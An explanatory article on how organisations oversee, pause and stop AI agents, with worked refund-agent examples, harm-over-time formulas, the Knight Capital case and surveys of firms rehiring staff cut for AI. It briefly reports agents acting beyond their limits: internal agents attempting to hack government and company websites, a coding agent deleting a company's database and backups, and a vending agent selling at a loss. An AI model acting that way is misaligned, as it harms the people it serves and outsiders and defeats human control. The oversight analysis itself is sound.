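# How organisations lose and regain control of the AI systems they run

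## What human oversight of a running AI system involves

Human oversight means people watching a running AI system with the knowledge, authority and means to change or stop what it does. Airlines, nuclear plants and factories have relied on human supervisors of automatic equipment for decades, and researchers have studied how such supervisors fail for about as long. At a 2025 seminar in Germany, computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers tried to agree on what the task requires when the equipment is AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting framework, which treats oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign people to, train them for and give them a place in its structure to do. Under this framework, oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

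### Agents, developers and deployers

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop at the core of every agent, in which it gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the AI model keeps the loop running without human intervention. How much good or harm an agent can do depends on its tools, its permissions and the other systems it can reach.

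Suppose an online retailer runs an agent that handles refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, works out the refund and instructs the payment system to pay it. No employee is involved in ordinary cases.

Trouble with such a system may not be visible in any single step. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that an incident with older AI might come down to one input and one output, whereas an incident with an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps and tool uses. The AI company Anthropic had a mild case in 2025, when it let its model Claude run an office vending machine. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents*, Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also kept selling metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Any one of those discounts might have looked normal, but the machine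 lost money over the month.

The developer builds the AI model and the deployer puts it to use. The retailer is a deployer, and the developer is the AI company whose model runs inside the refund agent. One company can be both. Often a third firm builds the finished product on top of the model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that developers understand the model better, while deployers understand the setting, and that a developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools. European law gives oversight duties to both developers and deployers, though unequally.

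### The people on duty

An operator runs or supervises the system day to day. At the retailer, this is a customer-service supervisor who handles the cases the agent passes on and monitors the totals. An on-call responder receives alerts and takes the first action while on duty, including at night and at weekends. This is often an engineer who knows the software well but knows little about the refund policy. Managers decide how much freedom the agent gets and how many people watch it. They also make decisions that affect more than one system, such as suspending all refunds for a day.

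*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is right, from oversight experts, who are trained to spot AI failures. Handling an alert about strange refunds takes both kinds of expertise. One person may fill more than one of these roles.

Someone also needs the decision right, which is the recognised authority to make a given decision, such as pausing a system, without asking anyone else. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a generic AI developer's chain of command from published safety frameworks, other company documents and enacted law. They found a named role with the authority to expand a deployment, but none with the authority to shrink one, or to pause, restrict or reroute a system. Companies may have assigned this authority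 privately, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, but outsiders cannot check.

### Before, during and after the action

People can approve each action beforehand, watch the system and step in, or review its work afterwards. Most organisations mix the three.

Prior approval is the strictest form of oversight. The agent proposes an action and a person approves or rejects it, so a bad action can be stopped before it happens, but the agent has to wait for an answer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Organisations therefore tend to require approval only for the actions that matter most. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Singapore's model framework calls for human approval for high-stakes decisions,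 irreversible actions and outlier behaviour, and at boundaries that the user has set. The retailer might let its agent pay refunds of up to £200 without approval and refer larger ones to a supervisor.

In one form of oversight, the agent acts without asking permission while a person watches and interrupts it if something looks wrong. How well this works depends mainly on how quickly the person intervenes.

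Reviewing a case afterwards is too late to change its outcome, but it can reveal a pattern and lead to a change in the system. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight, and add a compliance layer in which officers enforce laws and contracts. A radiologist who corrects one wrong AI report is doing real-time oversight, while a designer who notices that the tool has been getting worse for months is doing systemic oversight.

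Other AI systems now do most of the monitoring. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this that people read about one record in a million, or fewer, on the company's most-used internal platform. Staff in that position depend heavily on the monitors to flag anything that is wrong. This invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a flag, as correct and to check it too little.

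The timing of monitoring also matters. Carlucci and colleagues concluded from public descriptions that Anthropic and OpenAI both monitored their internal coding agents after a session had ended, so a warning could arrive when the code was already in use. In August 2026 OpenAI described a newer arrangement in which the first detectors run continuously while the model works.

### Pausing, stopping, containment and rollback

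"Switching off" an AI system can refer to several measures. Pausing suspends its activity and preserves its work, so the refund agent takes no new complaints but could resume where it left off. Stopping ends the run. Containment cuts off the system's access so that harm cannot spread while people investigate. If the retailer cancels the agent's credentials for the payment system, for example, it matters much less whether a copy of the agent is still running somewhere. Rollback returns the system or its data to an earlier state known to be good, such as by restoring yesterday's price list.

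Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that traditional tools such as kill-switches and rollback suit agents. They argue that a kill-switch needs triggering events that someone can specify in advance, and that an agent in a novel situation will often cause trouble nobody specified. This objection applies most strongly to switches that trip automatically, because a person with a stop button need only recognise the trouble when it happens. Their doubt about rollback is harder to answer. Rollback needs a safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects nobody can undo by stopping the system or restoring its data. For example, restoring the price list does not bring back money that customers have already received.

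### The four intervals

Intervention time runs from the start of harmful behaviour to its effective stop. It has four parts:

intervention time = noticing + judging + deciding + stopping

At 9 a.m. on a Saturday, a software update at the retailer makes the order database show an order's total next to every item in it. A customer who reports one broken cup now gets a refund for the whole dinner service.

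| Interval | What happens | Clock | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent overpays, and nobody knows until the refund total passes an alarm limit | 09:00–11:00 | 120 |
| Judging | The on-call responder suspects a product recall, then compares ten refunds with their orders | 11:00–11:25 | 25 |
| Deciding | The responder has no decision right over the agent and waits for a manager to ring back | 11:25–12:00 | 35 |
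| Stopping | The responder pauses the agent, then finds and cancels refunds still in the payment queue | 12:00–12:10 | 10 |

The total is 190 minutes, and the overpayments accumulate throughout. A faster off switch would have saved at most ten minutes. A better alarm could have saved nearly two hours, and giving the responder authority to decide could have saved another 35 minutes.

Repair begins at 12:10. Staff correct the database, work out which customers received too much, decide whether to ask for the money back, and test the agent before they restart it. Repair may take days, but it does not count towards intervention time because the agent is no longer adding to the damage.

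The intervals measure how long each step takes in the oversight process that Gaube and colleagues describe (monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene). Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar measure with three lags: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from flag to human review, and from review to remedy. They illustrate it with an incident that OpenAI disclosed. The company's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and someone stopped the run 2.5 hours after the review began. Noticing the behaviour therefore took at most 18 minutes. The figures don't break down the remaining 2.5 hours, so an outsider cannot tell whether staff spent them assessing the evidence, seeking permission or trying to stop the run. Each of these delays would call for a different remedy, which is why the intervals separate judging, deciding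 and stopping.

A default-to-pause rule limits the total time staff have to judge a warning and decide what to do, because they must pause the activity unless they can show within a set time that the warning is false. At OpenAI, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false positive. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the process halts immediately at that point, but OpenAI's own wording leaves the pause to people, who may act late. Under the same rule, the retailer's responder would have had to pause the agent by 11:30, whether or not the manager had rung back.

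### Being able to act, and having something that works

An intervention can fail because of the person or because of the means, and Gaube and colleagues keep the two apart. The first they call oversight capability, which has five elements:

- authority, meaning that the person has the necessary access and permissions;
- the skill to carry out the intervention;
- willingness, which depends on the person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility;
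- awareness, a correct understanding of what is going on;
- coordination with others who share the task.

The second is intervention feasibility, which is whether any action available at that moment would address the risk. Feasibility depends on the effort and cost of intervening, the urgency of the matter, the harm a mistaken intervention could do, and the policies in force.

The responder at the retailer had the skill to intervene and was aware of the problem after 25 minutes, but lacked the authority to act. If the firm grants that authority, the responder may discover next time that the only available switch also closes the shop's checkout on its busiest day. Training will not fix this, because the responder is already able to act and the problem is the switch. The reverse also happens, where an employee has a good stop button but is afraid to press it, and better engineering will do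 little to help.

Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on this scheme in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case it exposed a weakness, since there were two official overseers and each could leave the matter to the other. The trial tested whether the template helps people think through their arrangements, but did not measure whether harm fell. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact, in which case organisations may need to build limits into the system before they deploy it.

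### What it means to lose control

An organisation that runs agents can be said to have lost control when it cannot change the system's behaviour in time, whatever the cause. By this definition, the retailer lost control of its refunds for part of a Saturday, even though the fault lay in a database and the agent did not resist anyone. The definition is more useful to such an organisation than the drastic sense that "loss of control" often has in public debate. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, under which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

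Carlucci and colleagues use a similar definition for AI that developers run internally, and they too make time part of it. One hazard they trace is that a correct command to shut down an AI system may arrive after the damage is done, because the decision procedure was slow or the warning sat in a queue. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) take a compatible view from control theory, describing control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening in which the right action at the wrong time is still a failure. They also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Their concept of loss of control is much wider, however, and would cover cases such as a deadlocked parliament.

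"Loss of control" can mean anything from overpaid refunds to catastrophe, so it helps to grade the severity. Apollo Research, the research organisation where Pistillo and colleagues work, distinguishes deviations; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people can still contain; and "strict" loss of control.

### Dismissals, internal use and testing

Dismissals are relevant to human oversight in three ways. First, firms dismiss the staff who did or checked the work, and may lose their fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills and tools needed to do the work without the AI system. Second, AI systems that act as managers recommend dismissing workers, and those dismissals need oversight. Third, after a failure, companies dismiss or blame people, sometimes including those who could not have prevented it. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for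 the failings of designers and organisations.

Human oversight also covers systems that are not yet on sale. AI companies run their most capable agents internally first, and in large numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. According to Pistillo and colleagues, that year's first series of real-world loss-of-control incidents all began in internal deployment and included attempts by agents to hack government websites and other companies. In a statement quoted by eWeek, OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. In internal deployment, the developer is also the deployer, and its employees are the operators. Outsiders whose systems an agent reaches cannot pause it and depend on those employees to notice what it is doing.

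## How delay adds to the harm

The harm added by a slow intervention depends on how harm grows while the system keeps running. Ten extra minutes may add as much harm as the ten minutes before them, far more, or none because the damage is already complete. Each pattern has a simple model, in which T is the intervention time in hours.

### Three models of harm over time

Steady harm builds up at a constant rate:

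H = rT

Here H is the total harm and r is the harm per hour. If the retailer's refund agent overpays customers by £600 an hour, it cost the firm £1,900 over the 190 minutes that Saturday. Each minute costs £10, whether early or late, so the ten minutes it took to stop the agent cost £100.

Spreading harm speeds up. Word may get round that one broken cup earns a refund for the whole dinner service, so that more customers claim. If the rate of harm starts at r per hour and grows continuously at a rate g, it reaches r × e^(gt) after t hours, where e is the constant 2.718. Adding up the harm of every moment from the start to T (in calculus, integrating) gives the total:

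H = (r/g)(e^(gT) − 1)

The rate of harm doubles every 0.693/g hours, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If the rate doubles hourly, g is 0.693 and e^(gT) equals 2^T. The bracket, now 2^T − 1, is 1 after one hour, 3 after two and 7 after three, so stopping after three hours allows seven times as much harm as stopping after one. If the rate were steady, it would allow three times as much.

When harm spreads, the last minutes cost the most. If r is £600 an hour and the rate doubles hourly, the final ten minutes of the retailer's 190 cost about £850, compared with £100 at a steady rate. The harm depends only on the sum of the four intervals, so the firm can shorten any of them to the same effect. Replacing a slow off switch can therefore be worthwhile, even if it would make little difference when harm is steady.

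Some harm happens once and for all. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, gives the example of an email to the wrong person, which nobody can make unread. Suppose a fault could lead the refund agent to send one customer's records to another. Let λ (lambda) be the hazard rate per hour: in any short stretch of time, the chance of the event is λ times the length of the stretch, provided it has not happened already. The chance of getting through T hours without it is e^(−λT), so the chance that it has happened is:

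1 − e^(−λT)

The expected loss is this chance multiplied by L, the size of the loss. The table shows all three models, with r set at £600 an hour, the spreading harm doubling every hour, and λ set at 0.1 per hour.

| Hours until the stop | Steady harm | Spreading harm | Chance of the irreversible event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £600 | £866 | 9.5% |
| 2 | £1,200 | £2,597 | 18.1% |
| 3 | £1,800 | £6,059 | 25.9% |
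| 6 | £3,600 | £54,534 | 45.1% |

If the hazard is high, most of the danger lies in the first minutes. With λ at 2 per hour, the chance reaches 86% in one hour and 99.8% in three, so a team that cuts its intervention time from three hours to one gains little. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. No on-call responder works that fast, so protection against such an action, through required approval or narrower permissions, has to be in place beforehand.

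The PocketOS case also shows how hard it can be to tell whether an action is irreversible. *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, in Financial Express, reports that the founder, Jer Crane, still did not know after 30 hours whether the hosting company could recover the data, and that he later confirmed it was back. The recovery came too late to help people who, according to *I violated every principle I was given* in Live Science, had arrived to pick up their cars from rental firms that could not find their records.

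All three models assume that somebody eventually stops the system. For *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis involved no stop. In such cases, T ends only when the harm ends by itself.

### Pausing while someone checks

A responder who receives a warning does not yet know whether it is real. During the check, the responder can either let the system run or pause it. Let p be the chance that the warning is real, h the hourly harm if it is, and c the hourly cost of pausing, such as lost sales and manual work. An hour of checking then has these costs:

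| | Warning is real | Warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Let the system run | h | 0 |
| Pause it | c | c |

Letting the system run costs p × h on average, and pausing costs c either way. The responder should therefore pause when:

p × h > c

The length of the check doesn't affect the decision, because each further hour adds p × h to one side of the comparison and c to the other. Dividing both sides by h shows that pausing is justified when p is greater than c/h. People make the same comparison when they decide whether a chance of rain justifies moving an event indoors.

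Say a pause costs the retailer £200 an hour, and a warning has a 5% chance of being real. If the warning is about overpayments of £600 an hour, the expected harm is £30 an hour, so the agent should keep running while the responder checks. If it is about a fraud that could drain £10,000 an hour, the expected harm is £500 an hour, so the responder should pause the agent at once. Pausing is worth the cost when the chance that the warning is real is above 33% for the overpayments, or above 2% for the fraud.

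*Removable Defects* (2026) derives a similar threshold for AI systems that must either act or escalate a case, based on the waste from a false alarm and the loss from a miss. Higher stakes justify acting on weaker evidence, so an alarm level that suits small overpayments will be too high for fraud. The paper treats a system as badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change.

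The chance p also changes as evidence comes in, so the responder has to apply the rule more than once. By 11:25 on the retailer's Saturday, the responder had compared ten refunds with their orders and p was close to 1. The expected harm was then three times the cost of a pause. Waiting 35 minutes for the manager cost £350 in overpayments and avoided a pause that would have cost about £117.

The length of the check matters when harm spreads. Suppose p is 20%, and the harm starts at £600 an hour and doubles hourly. Letting the agent run during a one-hour check costs £173 on average, slightly less than the £200 for a pause. During a three-hour check it costs £1,212, about twice the £600 for a three-hour pause. A responder who expects a quick answer can let the agent run, but one who must wait several hours for a specialist should pause it. In a related result about alerts on AI agents, *When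 Evidence is Sparse* (2026) proves that under an ideal policy, a higher cost of delay never makes it better to wait longer before raising the alert.

The possibility of an irreversible loss adds another term. For a check short enough that the event remains unlikely, the rule becomes approximately:

p × (h + λL) > c

where λ is now the hazard rate if the warning is real. Take the 5% warning about overpayments, which did not justify a pause. If the same fault could also send customers' records to strangers, with λ at 0.1 per hour and a loss of £100,000, the expected harm rises from £30 to £530 an hour. The responder should now pause, although the evidence is no stronger than before.

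There are two reasons to pause at a lower p than the formula gives. First, staff can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but they cannot recover lost records. Second, the formula treats a loss of £100,000 as exactly a hundred times as bad as a loss of £1,000, but the larger loss is worse than that if it would bankrupt the firm.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order-routing software, SMARS, sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market for 45 minutes. SMARS was conventional software, not AI. It followed instructions that programmers had written and could not resist being stopped, whereas Perez fears that a capable agent might. The case is still useful for studying delay because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)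 investigated it in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

SMARS passed customers' orders on to exchanges, often in smaller pieces. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server the setting still activated Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

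The first signs came almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them. Knight could have fixed the server before the market opened and the losses began. In such a case, the pause rule has to account for harm that has not yet started. The hourly harm at 8:01 was nil, but a check that ran past 9:30 with SMARS still connected would have been extremely expensive.

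At 9:30 seven of Knight's servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth kept sending out orders. Senior staff saw positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit, which no automatic control enforced. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from. The monitoring tool lagged under the heavy volume and did not display the limits. The exchange also noticed the problem. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, reports its chief executive as saying that it contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. Noticing the problem therefore took only a small part of the 45 minutes, and the rest was spent judging what was wrong, deciding what to do and stopping the orders.

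Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which rolled those servers back to a faulty state. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. If staff had disconnected SMARS first, this mistake would have done no damage in the market. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

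By the time the orders stopped, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others, known as taking short positions. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes. The New York Times reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) that Knight's revenue for the previous quarter had been $289 million. KSL, in *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*, adds that the company's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Its rival Getco helped to rescue it and merged with it the next year. The SEC (2013) announced that the $12 million penalty came from its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

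The loss per minute is only an average. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that trading in all stocks on the exchange was 12% above its recent level in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the recent level, and then fell sharply. The excess grew almost tenfold in two minutes but only four- or fivefold in the next 25, which fits neither a constant r nor a constant g. Volume is also an imperfect guide to the loss, which depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. The steady model puts the loss at about $100 million if Knight had stopped after ten minutes, but the true figure would probably have been lower because trading was still building up.

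The pause rule still clearly favours disconnecting SMARS. h averaged about $613 million an hour, while Knight's revenue in the previous quarter was roughly $0.7 million per hour of trading. Even if disconnecting SMARS had cost the firm all its revenue during the pause, the break-even chance would have been about 0.1%. Nobody at Knight knew h that morning, but even an estimate a hundred times too low would have justified a pause at any chance above 12%. Customers might also have left after an outage, which would raise c, but hardly by enough to change the decision.

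### What the models leave out

Few cases are as clear as Knight's, and even there the figures came from an investigation that ended more than a year later. During an incident, p and h are guesses, and people with something to lose may dispute them. Perez describes how the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. But it argued that the weakness was narrow and already known and that no harm had been shown, and a formula could not have settled that dispute.

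A rough estimate of h can be enough to decide whether to pause. If a pause costs £200 an hour and h is between £1,000 and £50,000, the break-even chance is between 20% and 0.4%. A warning with a 30% chance of being real justifies a pause for any h in that range, and one with a 0.1% chance never does. If the chance is between 0.4% and 20%, staff can't decide from these figures alone and need a policy the firm chose in advance, such as OpenAI's rule of pausing unless they can rule out the danger in 30 minutes.

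Harm to people is even harder to include in the formula, because people can dispute any price put on an injury or a death. Instead of setting a price, an organisation can choose the highest chance of harm it will accept per incident. If the hazard rate for a serious injury is 0.001 per hour and the organisation accepts a chance of at most one in 10,000, T can be no more than 0.1 hours, or six minutes.

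The firm pays for a pause, but outsiders may bear much of the harm from delay. The SEC found that in 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%. Some other investors therefore got worse prices than they would have had, and some got better ones. A firm that counts only its own losses in h will pause too rarely.

The simple rule also depends on pausing being safe. Perez points out that even an escalator's emergency button can injure riders, because it stops the steps at once. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can come to a halt "in a safe state", though Perez complains that the law rarely specifies what counts as a safe state.

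To allow for this, let s be the one-off cost of stopping and restarting, including any harm the stop itself is likely to do, and d the length of the check in hours. The responder should pause when:

p × h × d > c × d + s

For the retailer's possible fraud, p × h is £500 an hour and c is £200 an hour. If an abrupt stop leaves half-finished refunds that cost £400 to sort out, a pause is worthwhile only when the check will take longer than 80 minutes. *RESCUE* (2026) similarly accounts for the need to reset a robot by hand after each stop, and calculates how few false alarms a monitor must raise for stopping to be worthwhile.

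A gentler stop reduces s. If there is no emergency, the agent could finish the refund it is working on and take no new ones. A partial pause can also reduce c. Suppose overpayments put £600 an hour at risk, and a warning about them has a 10% chance of being real. The expected harm is £60 an hour, which does not justify a full pause costing £200 an hour. But if refunds above £50 account for £480 of the £600, and holding only those refunds costs £40 an hour, the partial pause is worthwhile because it prevents £48 of expected harm an hour.

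The cost of a pause depends heavily on whether anyone can do the agent's work in the meantime. The figure of £200 an hour is based on the retailer still having staff who know how to handle refunds. If it has let them go and a pause now costs £1,000 an hour, the break-even chance for the £10,000-an-hour fraud rises from 2% to 10%. The 5% warning would then no longer justify an immediate pause, so the agent would keep running while the responder checks.

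## Cutting the staff who did or checked the work

A company can weaken its control over an AI system long before any incident by dismissing the people who used to do the system's work. The retailer's refund clerks knew, though nobody had written it down, that one supplier's plates often arrive chipped. They would have noticed if a claim for one cup listed the price of a whole dinner service. When the responder paused the agent, the clerks could have worked through the queue themselves.

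Suppose the retailer dismisses the clerks and keeps two supervisors. Fewer people now see the refunds, so errors are likely to take longer to notice. They also take longer to judge, because the responder has nobody to ask whether a pattern is normal. Managers are reluctant to order a pause because customers would have to wait. After a year of handling only unusual cases, the supervisors may also have become slow at ordinary refunds.

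An organisation saves on wages immediately but may not notice these losses for months. Nicole Gorton of the recruitment firm Robert Half warns in Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* that some gaps show only once AI tools are in daily use, and that knowledge of clients and systems is costly to rebuild.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, 45 of these were customer-service jobs that the bank planned to replace with an AI voice bot that answers phone calls. International Business Times UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

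But staff said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to the staff and was letting them choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy.

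It isn't clear that the bot worked badly. Thubron, in *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI*, blames it for the rise in calls, but the bank admitted only to a mistake about staffing. Both sides could have been right about the calls if the bot handled 2,000 a week that staff would otherwise have taken, while other demand added 3,000. The union complained that the bank would not be open about its call volumes, so outsiders cannot check.

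Whatever the cause, the bank was using its fallback capacity on ordinary days. A call centre relies on overtime and team leaders when a system fails, and a team leader who is answering calls has less time to check other people's work. The bank reversed the decision cheaply because it acted within weeks, while the affected staff could still choose to stay. A year later, it would probably have had to recruit and train replacements.

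### Klarna and Ford

The AI assistant at Klarna, a Swedish payments company, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all customer chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna's workforce fell from 3,800 to 2,000 by 2024. Gizmodo reports that the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed the fall to "natural attrition", meaning that Klarna did not replace people who left. Shrinking this way avoids dismissals, but the company does not choose which employees leave or what knowledge it loses with them.

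In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost in its decisions and that the result was "lower quality". The company began testing a scheme in which customer-service agents work remotely and log in when they want to. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that Klarna hoped eventually to replace the few thousand human agents it used through outsourcing firms. Klarna had therefore always had people who could answer customers, although most of them worked for other companies.

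Klarna also kept its AI assistant. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring the freelance agents. The assistant continued to handle around two-thirds of enquiries, according to Outsource Accelerator, and by early 2026 Klarna said it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700 at first. Siemiatkowski said Klarna was hiring people for the quality of service and so that it could promise customers they could always reach a human. Staff who log in on demand could also help if the assistant had to be off for a day, provided they know the work and enough of them are free.

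Ford's case concerns experience more than headcount. In June 2026 the carmaker said it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers over three years, after automated quality tools had fallen short. Charles Poon, the vice president in charge of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had "mistakenly" expected that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Motor1 also quotes Poon as admitting that Ford had paid too little attention to engineers who had been through many product cycles. Thubron explains that much of what these engineers knew was undocumented, so the AI's training data lacked it. For example, an engineer who has seen the same seal leak on three models would know to check it on the fourth, even if no design requirement mentions it.

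Ford has not said that all 350 were dismissed because of AI, as International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* points out. Many were former employees and others came from suppliers, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. The case is good evidence that Ford's tools lacked something its experienced staff had, but weak evidence about the effects of mass dismissals.

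The engineers now train younger colleagues and help to reprogram the AI tools. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* reports that Ford has also added more than 100,000 AI-powered validation tests. In June 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of new-car quality, its best result in 16 years, and its chief executive said that lower warranty and recall costs were saving hundreds of millions of dollars. Because Ford changed its staff and its testing over the same period, the ranking doesn't show how much the engineers contributed.

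### What the rehiring surveys measure

Several companies have surveyed employers or workers about how common such reversals are. Robert Half surveyed about 2,000 US hiring managers. According to International Business Times UK, 32% said their organisation had cut a role or let someone go, mainly because of productivity gains from AI or automation, and later rehired for that exact role. Those managers' reasons for rehiring included knowledge or context that AI could not replace (40%), a greater need for human oversight or quality control than expected (38%), and smaller productivity gains than expected (35%).

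Robert Half has also published the 32% with a different denominator. Its press release, *Is the UK set for a wave of AI correction recruitment?*, gives it as a share of the managers "who eliminated a role primarily because of AI". About 640 managers reported a reversal if the figure applies to all 2,000 surveyed, but only 160 did if it applies to those who had cut a role and there were, for example, 500 of them.

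Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning services, surveyed over 1,000 senior business leaders in 2025. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that 39% had cut jobs because of AI, and that 55% of those, or about 21% of all the leaders, said it had been the wrong decision. These leaders regretted the cuts but may not have rehired anyone. A second Orgvue survey, from March 2026, found that 32% of organisations that had cut jobs in the expectation of savings from AI had later taken staff back. This is similar to Robert Half's figure only if that figure is also a percentage of the firms that made cuts.

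SHL, a talent-management company, commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 workers in the US and as many in the UK in June and July 2026. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI* reports that nearly one in five US respondents said they had lost their job because of AI and that their employer had then asked them to return. That share of all US workers would be some 30 million people. Yet employers cited AI for only 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, the highest monthly total on record (Quartz, 2026), and a year at that rate would come to fewer than half a million. Announcements miss many dismissals, but hardly enough to explain the difference. The People Matters headline describes the figure as a share of workers laid off because of AI, which is a different and far more plausible result.

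Employment records give a lower number. The analytics firm Visier found, in data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, that employers rehired about 5.3% of the people they had laid off. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) adds that this rate had been fairly stable since 2018, with a recent rise that Visier could not explain. The 5.3% is compatible with the 32% because Visier counted people, whatever the reason for their dismissal, while a manager who cut ten roles and refilled one with someone new could answer yes to Robert Half. Visier's measure is more relevant to undocumented knowledge, because a new hire does not bring that knowledge back.

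Careerminds ran the survey that comes closest to measuring fallback capacity. In February 2026 it surveyed 600 human-resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. After AI-led layoffs, 32.9% said that they had lost critical skills and 28.1% said that the remaining staff could not fill the gap, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds*. These figures reflect respondents' opinions, and nobody tested the staff's skills.

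None of these surveys can show that job cuts made an AI system harder to control. To show that, researchers would have to compare how quickly similar firms with and without the cuts caught and stopped errors. The companies behind the surveys also sell recruitment, planning or other staffing services, so they benefit when employers worry about having cut too deeply. Firms may also rehire for reasons unrelated to the AI. In Robert Half's Canadian survey, 38% of the managers who had rehired cited rising business demand, the same share that cited oversight, according to HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*.

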